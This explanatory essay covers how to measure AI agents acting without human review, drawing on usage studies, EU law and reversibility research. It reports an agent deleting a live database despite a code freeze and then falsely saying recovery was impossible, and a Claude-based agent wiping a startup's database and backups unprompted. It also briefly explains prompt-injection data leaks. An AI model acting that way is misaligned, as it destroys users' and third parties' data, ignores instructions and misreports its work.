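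The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented material, usually citations. It contained 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a post on the blog TinyApps. It includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but it can only contain cases that a court noticed and wrote about.

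The count therefore shows that this happens often, but not the rate per filing, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-drafted text and the database leaves out lawyers who find and delete an invented case. Courts are also unusually good at finding such errors, because each side has a reason to check the other's citations. A company's internal report may never get a reader with that motive, so similar mistakes could survive there much longer.

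Better research tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also reports that one state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule makes filers responsible for their citations, whatever tool they used.

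Under the working definition, the lawyers' filing does not count as unattended consequential action by an AI system, because the lawyers took the last step. The same is true when a programmer runs a copied script without reading it. The court still received a brief citing cases that did not exist. A count of only the actions taken by AI systems will miss this kind of harm, which can happen without an agent or tools.

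### Output that reaches people or software unread

In API traffic, there may be no lawyer, technical writer or anyone else who reads the text before it is used. A company's program receives the reply and does whatever its developers designed it to do. Appel and colleagues attributed the high automation share of this traffic to the fact that programs send the requests, but that doesn't explain what happens to the replies.

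The company with the customer mail system could show Claude's draft to an employee, who can edit it before sending it, or have the program send it immediately. Anthropic could receive the same request and return the same text in both cases. The classifier would then have to give them the same label, since the difference lies entirely in the company's own software.

A case from Canada shows what can happen in the second version. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who needed to travel after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow that. He bought the ticket, and Air Canada refused him the discount. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It is unclear whether the chatbot used a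 language model, but one connected to a website in the same way could cause the same problem.

Moffatt read the message, but he couldn't have stopped it from being sent, and he had little reason to suspect that the airline's own website was wrong. A customer is therefore a poor substitute for an employee who checks messages before they go out. Complaints can reveal a fault in the system, but only after someone has relied on a wrong message.

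The output may also go to another program. A model might sort incoming mail into complaints and questions, and a mistake would send a letter to the wrong department. A model given a similar request might sort insurance claims into those to pay and those to refuse. If the company's software then issues the refusals automatically, a mistake could cost a family money it needs. Both uses would probably count as directive.

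In such a case, it makes sense to treat the model and the company's software together as the AI system that produces the effect. No person takes the last step, unlike in the court filings. The model may not have used any tools. It returned one word, and ordinary software acted on it. So an unattended consequential action can occur without an agent, and it would not appear in a count of tool calls.

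### What European data protection law requires

Well before chatbots became common, European law addressed the question of when a human's involvement counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

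The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it or when the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that this would not be enough, because human involvement has to be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who approves hundreds of refusals a day without opening the files would fail this standard.

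The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

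The Court rejected this distinction and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually could not explain it.

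The SCHUFA ruling differs from the working definition, which depends on who takes the last step. Under the ruling, a credit score could count as the decision even if a bank employee completed the process. Similar reasoning might apply if a recruiter asked a chatbot to score job applications and rejected almost everyone with a low score, although the ruling concerned a credit agency.

The Court did not say how often a human must depart from a score before they no longer draw on it strongly. Frequent agreement does not prove strong reliance, because a careful person would also agree with a very accurate system most of the time. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a better test is what people do when the output is wrong. A bank employee who approves creditworthy applicants despite mistakenly low scores is contributing something, even if such cases are rare.

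Article 22 protects individuals from significant decisions about them, so it would normally not cover an invented citation or faulty code. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. The proposed wording does not specify how much a human has to do for a decision to stop being solely automated.

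## Measuring single actions instead of conversations

A directive share counts every conversation once, whether Claude translates a document or edits hundreds of files. People worried about unsupervised AI systems probably care more about the edits, so the number of actions in each kind of conversation matters.

Suppose 32 of 100 sampled conversations are directive, which matches the Claude.ai share in November 2025. If the directive conversations average ten tool calls and the others average two, directive conversations account for 320 of 456 calls, or 70%. If the averages are reversed, they account for 64 of 744 calls, or 9%, even though 32% of conversations are directive in both cases. Averages can mislead too, since one long coding session may contain more calls than the rest of the sample combined.

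Tool calls also differ in their consequences. To answer one customer, the overnight mail system might use one call to read the message, another to look up the order and a third to send the reply. Only the last call affects the customer. An agent could take one consequential action in every task and still have a low share of consequential calls if it reads a lot before it acts.

### How Anthropic scored 998,481 tool calls

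In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic counted tool calls because it could not see how its API customers had built their agents. A customer may run one agent or several that pass work to each other, but Anthropic can recognise a tool call in either case.

The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the public API. Claude read each call along with the customer's standing instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point. This context matters because a command to delete a file might remove a temporary copy or the only copy.

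Claude then scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means no consequences if the action went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score is low if the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions and high if it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment rather than rigid criteria for each level, so that the scores could reflect considerations the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

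The table shows some of the clusters that Anthropic published, in slightly simplified wording.

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Running automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Watching email and alerting operators to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving medical records for users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
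| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The system checks scored high for autonomy, presumably because nobody asks for each one. They scored close to the minimum for risk, since an agent that only reads status information can do little damage beyond missing a fault or raising a false alarm. When an agent retrieves a medical record, a user has asked for it and the agent has little to decide. But the agent could show the wrong patient's record, or show a record to someone who has no right to see it.

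The record request could easily count as directive. The label is harder to apply to the system check, since a timer may have started it.

Anthropic chose these clusters for their extreme scores, so they can't show how strongly autonomy and risk are related overall. Across all the clusters, risk was mostly low, autonomy varied more widely, and few clusters scored high on both. Agents with autonomy scores of 3 to 4 did small, well-defined jobs such as making restaurant reservations, while those above 6 did jobs such as sorting customer service requests.

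The averages can also hide dangerous actions. If nine calls in a cluster score 1 for risk and the tenth scores 10, the average is 1.9, which is lower than the score for cryptocurrency trading. This could matter for customer service, where most messages are routine but a few involve large refunds or threats.

### What a sample of tool calls leaves out

The alarming cluster with the hidden code may be a test, because Anthropic believes that many of its riskiest clusters are evaluations, in which someone checks whether a model will do something harmful. Claude could not reliably separate tests from real use, and good tests are often designed to look real. Anthropic also could not tell whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered. The score of 2.2 seems low for an agent trading large amounts of real money, but it would make sense if many of the trades were simulated or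 small.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long jobs. A coding agent that makes 1,000 edits for one programmer contributes as many calls as a customer service agent that issues 1,000 refunds with one call each. Anthropic acknowledged that this overrepresents software work relative to work that takes fewer actions to finish.

This affects one of the study's best-known results, that software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few percentage points. The Decoder reported the finding in stronger terms, under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But about half of the calls were outside software engineering, and software's share of jobs is probably lower than its share of calls.

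Because Anthropic can't group API requests into sessions, a single call can also be misleading. Suppose an agent overwrites a file by mistake and restores it two calls later. The sample might include only the first call, which would look worse than what happened. Conversely, several calls that each look harmless can add up to something damaging.

Later human review is also invisible, so an agent that submits a change to a company's software may look highly autonomous even if a person must approve the change before it reaches users. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's estimates that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop and that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

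Like the 1-to-5 autonomy score for conversations, these scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. Claude also both took the actions and rated them. Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where possible, but for privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the customers' data themselves.

Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers. If a single company let an agent control industrial equipment, that use would probably be missing from the results, however high its risk score. This is a significant gap for studying consequential action, because the most dangerous uses may well be rare.

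### Turns, sessions and tokens

Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so it can follow a whole piece of work there. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If an agent overwrote a file and then restored it, the session would include both actions. However, the data cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

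The February study also measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A reader could easily miss this rise in an average, and even more easily in the share of directive conversations. Anthropic pointed out that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a more capable model may finish the same work faster. Claude Code can also hand parts of a job to other copies of Claude working in parallel, so a short turn may contain a lot of activity.

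A product's name can be a misleading guide to what its AI does. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI data to study Codex, an OpenAI agent for coding and other work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of turns with the ChatGPT chatbot. About two in five turns with the agent therefore used no external tool. Johnston and colleagues cautioned that tool use is itself an imperfect sign of agency, since a simple conversation can involve a tool.

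The same paper shows that agents can look much more important when usage is measured in tokens, or small pieces of text, instead of users. Fewer than 1% of individual users active on either product over 28 days had used Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the tokens that the two products produced for this group. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex, and it generated 63.3% of the tokens. But token counts are a poor measure of consequences, because a long report takes thousands of tokens and a command that deletes a database may take a dozen.

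Johnston and colleagues argued that the relevant unit for agents is a delegated workflow, and that counts of chats and active users may become less informative as agents spread. They also estimated how long an experienced person would need to do what users asked of Codex. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would have taken a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates come from a classifier and a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, but the increase is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what people delegate.

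The size of a task doesn't determine its effects. An agent could spend hours analysing data without changing anything outside its own folder, or it could cancel a hotel booking with one tool call. Johnston and colleagues sorted requests by the outcome the user wanted and disregarded incidental tool use, so their categories don't show what Codex changed along the way.

All of these measures have another weakness for studying unattended work. Anthropic's session and turn data cover interactive use of Claude Code, and Johnston and colleagues left turns run by batch scripts out of their figures on how long Codex works. Those limits make sense for studying how people work with agents, but they exclude the runs a person is least likely to be watching. Anthropic's sample of API calls presumably includes many such runs.

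### Tools that read and tools that act

Another approach is to look at what agents can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly listed tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside tools and data. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. A server for a mailbox might offer one tool that searches messages and another that sends them.

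Stein used Claude to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each labeled 100 tools and agreed with Claude's classification 81% of the time.

About half of the published tools were for perception and 36% were for action, but action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Their share of downloads bears more directly on consequential action than the share of directive conversations does, because an agent with no action tools can't change anything outside itself, though it can still mislead a user who then acts on what it reports.

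However, downloads don't measure how often agents use a tool. A developer may install a server once and have an agent use it thousands of times, or never. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a calendar server has one tool for reading events and three for changing them, installing it adds three uses of action tools to the count, even if the agent only reads events. The figures also leave out the ready-made connections in products such as Claude.ai. Stein warned that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

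The rise in action tools came mainly from general-purpose tools for operating a browser or a computer. An agent can use the same browser tool to look up a train or buy a ticket, and Stein acknowledged that the method cannot classify what agents do with such tools. Some of the growth in "action" may therefore come from agents that only read web pages.

To estimate what was at stake, Stein matched the tools to occupations and used a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems management. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of public servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

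An occupation is only a rough guide to the stakes of a particular tool. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, although both would belong to a high-stakes field. The data also look the same whether a company lets an agent make payments freely or has an employee approve each one.

Software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, making it even more dominant here than in Anthropic's study. This is unsurprising, since Stein took the download figures from two sites where programmers get code packages.

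### Browser agents

The results are very different for people who use an agent to browse the web. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity whose assistant can operate websites for the user. It used data from July to October 2025 to count what it calls agentic queries, which are requests that lead the assistant to take control of the browser or act in another application, such as an email program.

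The definition excludes requests that use only web search or code execution, on the grounds that these exchange information with the outside world without changing it. This makes it stricter than Anthropic's definition of an agent, which includes systems that run code.

Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of agentic queries, learning and research 21%, media and entertainment 16%, and shopping 10%. More than half of agentic queries were for personal use. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%, followed by summarising research and by creating or editing documents, at about 7% each. Programming, which dominates the other datasets, was only one of nine kinds of productivity task. Yang and colleagues excluded business customers, which probably makes the difference from those datasets larger.

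Many of these requests had little potential to affect anyone else. An agent that takes over the browser to find and summarise research is acting under the study's definition, but the result is much like an answer in a chat window. The study's detailed categories are more useful for identifying consequential action because they separate searching for a product from buying it, and summarising emails from sending or deleting them.

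A query can still contain many actions. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a request to unsubscribe from every promotional mailing that arrives more than twice a month. That single query could affect dozens of mailing lists, possibly including one the user wanted to keep. The classifier worked from a description of the user's intent, so it might not distinguish a completed purchase from one that failed at the checkout. The researchers also dropped the rare queries that triggered several calls to the browser or other applications, because a single call made the user's intent clearer. The dropped queries may have included some of the most complicated jobs.

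*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, instead assessed whole products. It gave Comet the highest autonomy rating of any agent it covered. Once a user starts a task, Comet carries on by itself, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. These ratings are useful for comparing how companies design their agents, but a product's rating is the same whether a user asks it to summarise a lecture or buy a plane ticket.

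## Which actions matter and which can be undone

Booking the wrong plane ticket does more harm than getting a lecture summary wrong. The airline may charge for a cancellation, and the booking takes a seat that another traveller could have had. People often call an action serious without distinguishing how much harm it does, whether someone can undo it and whom it affects.

### Size, reversibility and reach

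The size of an effect is how much harm it would do if nobody corrected it. Its reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how hard that would be. Its reach is whether it affects people outside the session.

Suppose a photographer has an agent tidy the files on a studio computer. The agent might permanently delete one blurred test shot or a year of the photographer's own landscapes, and these mistakes differ only in size. If the photographer had backed up the landscapes that morning, they could be restored, so deleting them would differ from the permanent loss only in reversibility. If the agent instead permanently deleted pictures that a client had stored at the studio and valued just as much, the mistake would differ from permanently deleting the landscapes only in reach, because the loss would fall on someone other than the photographer.

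The second condition for unattended consequential action, that the effect matters and is hard to undo, combines size and reversibility. Reach often makes an effect harder to reverse, but it isn't a separate condition. The photographer could have followed the agent's work and interrupted it, but the client had no chance to. If the agent had emailed the client's pictures to a stranger, a backup would not have helped.

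### Autonomy and efficacy

An agent that acts freely can't necessarily do much. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treated how freely an agent acts and how much it can do as separate dimensions. They defined autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and graded it from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At level 5, the system performs all its tasks without oversight.

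Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive its environment and causally affect it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrasted an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Efficacy and autonomy can vary independently. A program that plays chess against itself all night needs no supervision and changes nothing outside the game. A bank's agent that transfers money only when a clerk orders it to has little autonomy, but its transfers move real money.

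Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by how much it can change, from nothing to almost everything, and by where it operates. In a simulated environment, someone can often reset the system. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all three. An agent with a limited range of actions scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one.

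A chat window without tools is a mediated environment, since the technical writer has to publish the Markdown page before it affects anyone else. The overnight mail system is harder to classify because it moves no physical objects but needs no person to carry out its decisions, and an email can't be undone once a customer has read it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel presented their scores as initial guidance and suggested that speed, scale or reversibility could be added. Reversibility seems the most important for agents that work entirely in software, because the same delete command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the backups.

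The efficacy of a single model also changes with its tools and surroundings. Stein drew a related distinction between an agent's autonomy, which depends on how a developer configures it, and the actions it can take, which depend on its tools. The directive label ignores an agent's tools, so a session can be directive at any level of efficacy.

### What it takes to undo an action

Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, according to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls. *POLAR* itself scores reversibility on a graded scale, because undoing an action can require resources and have side effects.

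Waghmare and Sufi (2026) proposed five classes in *Can You Undo It?*. The table shortens their definitions and adds an example of each class from their study.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Read a database |
| Restorable | The agent's user can put back the exact earlier state | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
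| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Create a database table, then delete it |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a browser tab |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Send content to outsiders |

In this scheme, exact restoration requires that someone has a complete record of the earlier state, that the user can restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything an agent did may meet only the first requirement.

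Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims on small, artificial examples. In one experiment, they tried to undo an edit to a file that a second writer had since changed. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged, so a person would still have to resolve the conflict. An office that restores a shared document to undo an agent's mistake could therefore lose work that someone else has done since.

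They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a simple text box in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons. The setups differed in several ways, so this is not a fair comparison of browsers. But the results do show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone, since a user whose tab is closed may lose nothing or an hour's writing.

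Even an ordinary message can be hard to classify. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its graphical interface, classifies a mistaken notification as "compensatable" because the agent can send a cancellation. Both positions are reasonable, since a second message can correct the time of an appointment but can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. The design's undo screen marks the effects that the system can't automatically compensate for, so that users don't mistake a partial recovery for a complete one.

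### What the 0.8% figure means

In its February 2026 agent study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. It called the overall results reassuring but warned that averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

The share can be low even if agents regularly take irreversible actions, because they read so much before they act. If every job took 100 calls and one was irreversible, the share would be 1%.

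The share of jobs with an irreversible effect could be well above the 0.8% share of calls, because long coding jobs contribute more calls to Anthropic's sample. A customer service agent might send something in nearly every job, while a coding agent might make hundreds of edits without affecting anyone outside the project. Calls are not independent, but if they were, and each had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 100-call job would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one irreversible call.

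At this rate, a service that handled ten million tool calls a day would take about 80,000 irreversible actions. Most would presumably be correct, and many would be as minor as a meeting reminder. But if one in a thousand were a harmful mistake, that would be 80 a day. The mistakes may also come in clusters. Stein pointed out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a single faulty update could cause similar failures in many places at once.

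Small classification errors could also change the estimate a lot because irreversible calls are rare. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 200 reversible calls, about 5,000 of the 8,000 flagged calls would be false alarms. Any irreversible calls it missed would make the true figure higher.

Reversibility is difficult to judge, as Waghmare and Sufi's data illustrate. They drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a selection, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo, and six put it in an easier one. Agreement on only half of the tools is more striking because the two sets of ratings were not independent. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, and a classifier that reads a single tool call has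 to make the same assumptions.

In the draft, 115 of the 536 tools (21%) were irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, which measures how agents use tools rather than which tools are available.

The 0.8% figure also doesn't account for the size of an action's effects, so it includes trivial reminders and excludes costly outages that engineers can eventually repair. The share of actions that meet the second condition of the test could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

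### Reversible steps with a permanent result

Suppose an agent is short of disk space. It deletes a company's old backups, which someone could replace by copying the live records again. It then overwrites the live records with a cleaned-up version, which someone could undo if a backup existed. Each step looks reversible on its own, but after both, the original records are gone.

Claude could see the conversation up to each call when it classified Anthropic's sample, so it might have noticed at the second step that the backups were gone. It could not have known at the first step what would follow. If two agents had divided the work, the conversation leading to the second step might not have mentioned the backups.

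Researchers have begun to design tests for this problem. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, is based on the observation that steps that look reasonable in isolation can add up to unauthorised access or destruction. *SEAM* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a careful reader must find the user's instruction and each screen harmless on its own, and the harm exists only when they are combined.

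For example, one page might mention that a colleague has a nut allergy, another list the ingredients of a cake, and a third show that the cake is for that colleague. No page is alarming on its own, and the last tool call is an ordinary purchase. In *SEAM*, the risk lies in the final, irreversible confirmation of a task whose shortest route is 10 to 12 steps. Each task has a harmless version with one fact changed, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

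Sequences also matter when someone deliberately attacks an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Reading a confidential file has no effect outside the session, and neither does visiting an ordinary web page, but an agent that does both can leak the file's contents in the web request. A safeguard that treats all reading as harmless will miss this kind of leak.

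Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that depends on the agent's earlier steps. Once an agent has read data, any tool that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of agents in existing benchmarks. It would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule based only on whether a call reads or writes would have required approval in 18.

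The extra protection added few requests for approval. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule triggered 1,904 requests and the simpler one triggered 1,895. However, all 11 additional cases depended on treating web visits as a possible leak, and the recordings cannot show how the agents or their users would have responded to a request for approval. The result is better evidence that earlier steps matter than that this particular rule would prevent harm in practice.

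### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

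Lemkin was an active user who had been writing publicly about his work with the service for several days, and a project with that much back-and-forth might well count as task iteration or a feedback loop. But the freeze was only an instruction. It did not require a person to approve the agent's next command, and the agent still had the technical ability to delete the database.

In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him the deletion could not be rolled back because all versions of the database were gone. He then found that the rollback worked. SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed the recovery and attributed the agent's claim of irreversible loss to hallucination. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

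The false claim by Replit's agent is somewhat relevant to the 0.8% figure, which also depends on a model's judgment of what is irreversible. Replit's agent and Anthropic's classifier are different systems, so the mistake is weak evidence of how often Claude is wrong. But it shows that a model with access to a database can still be wrong about whether a usable backup exists.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

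The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that, according to the explanation PocketOS founder Jer Crane later got from the agent, it had tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, since it may be a plausible story produced after the fact, but Railway confirmed that the deletion happened.

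If the agent had received its task in one request, this session would probably count as directive. But nobody asked for the deletion, so even a perfect description of the request would not have revealed it. Crane said Railway's system required no confirmation before a call that wiped both the data and the backups. Once the call went out, a person watching the screen would have had only seconds to react.

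The agent's actions affected people who had never used it. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car. Crane spent hours helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS had a usable backup, but it was three months old.

As Tom's Hardware reported, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the newer data, which early coverage had treated as permanently lost. Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's blog that the customer had all its data back. Railway already delayed some deletions before the accident, but deletions through its API took effect at once and customers could not undo them. The company changed this after the accident.

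Both databases were recovered, but Lemkin's was easier to restore. He could use a rollback once he discovered that it worked. PocketOS depended on its provider's engineers, so its deletion belongs in Waghmare and Sufi's "hard to recover" class. Restoring the data could not undo the hours that rental staff had spent searching for bookings or the time customers had waited at the counter.

Both deletions meet the first condition of the test, because the agent produced the effect. They also come close to meeting the third, because neither an instruction nor a user at the keyboard gave anyone a chance to stop the command in time. Whether they meet the second is less clear. For several days PocketOS had good reason to believe its data was lost, and a definition based only on the final state of the database would exclude almost all of that harm.

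Other accidents may have no such recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server and left the show unable to air. Disclosure is even harder to repair, because no backup can make exposed records private again. Stein mentions agents in real use whose mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

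Such accidents are hard to find in usage data. The PocketOS deletion was a single tool call, so in a random sample of calls it would have the same weight as opening a file. In a count of conversations, the session would be one more coding task. The public learned about both database deletions because the people affected wrote about them. A less visible error, such as an agent sending a customer the wrong information, may never be reported publicly.

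A sample of customer conversations would not include accidents in a developer's own tests and training runs. Developers test models before release and deliberately give them difficult or dangerous tasks. If a test environment is not properly isolated, an agent could damage real systems, and the directive share would stay the same however serious the harm.

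## Whether a person reviews an agent's work, and when

A person can review an agent's action before it happens, while the agent is working or after it has finished. The company with the overnight mail system could have an employee approve each reply before it goes out. It could also have someone watch the replies as they go out, ready to switch the system off, or read the sent mail the next morning.

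Only approval reliably gives a person the chance to prevent an irreversible effect, because the system cannot send the email until the employee agrees. The employee still has to notice the mistaken refund promise. Someone who watches the screen can stop a reply only if it appears long enough before the system sends it. Otherwise they see the first mistaken promise go out and can prevent only later ones. The person who reads the emails in the morning is too late to stop any of them, but can write to the customers and correct the system's instructions before the next night.

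Whether a review comes in time depends on when the effect occurs, which may be well after the agent has finished. A programmer who reads an agent's code after the agent has stopped is still approving it if the code cannot reach users until the programmer accepts it. A delay can also help. If the mail system held every reply for ten minutes, the person at the screen would have time to stop one.

### Five roles for the user

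*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table applies the distinction between approval, monitoring and inspection to these levels.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Main form of review |
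|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plan and direct all the work | Approval |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over the agent's tasks | Monitoring |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes | Monitoring |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs help or permission | Approve or refuse certain actions | Approval of selected actions |
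| Observer | Makes every decision itself | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | Mostly inspection |

Feng and colleagues illustrated all five levels with the same model, tools, environment and request, which was for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. When the user is an observer, the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and writes the report by itself. Neither the request nor the model's ability determines how much a person reviews. An approver who confirms one action and an observer who confirms none could also leave very similar transcripts, and both sessions might count as directive.

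A higher level of autonomy does not always mean weaker protection. The approver's agent is at the second-highest level, but if it must ask before promising a refund, the approver can prevent the effect that matters most. A collaborator is much more involved, yet may be too busy with their own share of the work to notice what the agent is doing.

The approver's role depends on the agent asking for approval at the right moments, but Feng and colleagues acknowledged that agents may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also warned that disengaged users may approve requests without thinking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

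In their scheme, the "user" can be another AI system, so one agent could approve another's actions. Under the working definition, an AI approver would be a separate safeguard, like Anthropic's automated monitor, and would not make an action attended.

### How people supervise Claude Code

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to auto-approve. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved Claude's actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

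Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, whereas someone who lets Claude run has to step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical and wrote that experienced users give Claude more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some of them may have read every step and found nothing to correct, while others may not have been watching.

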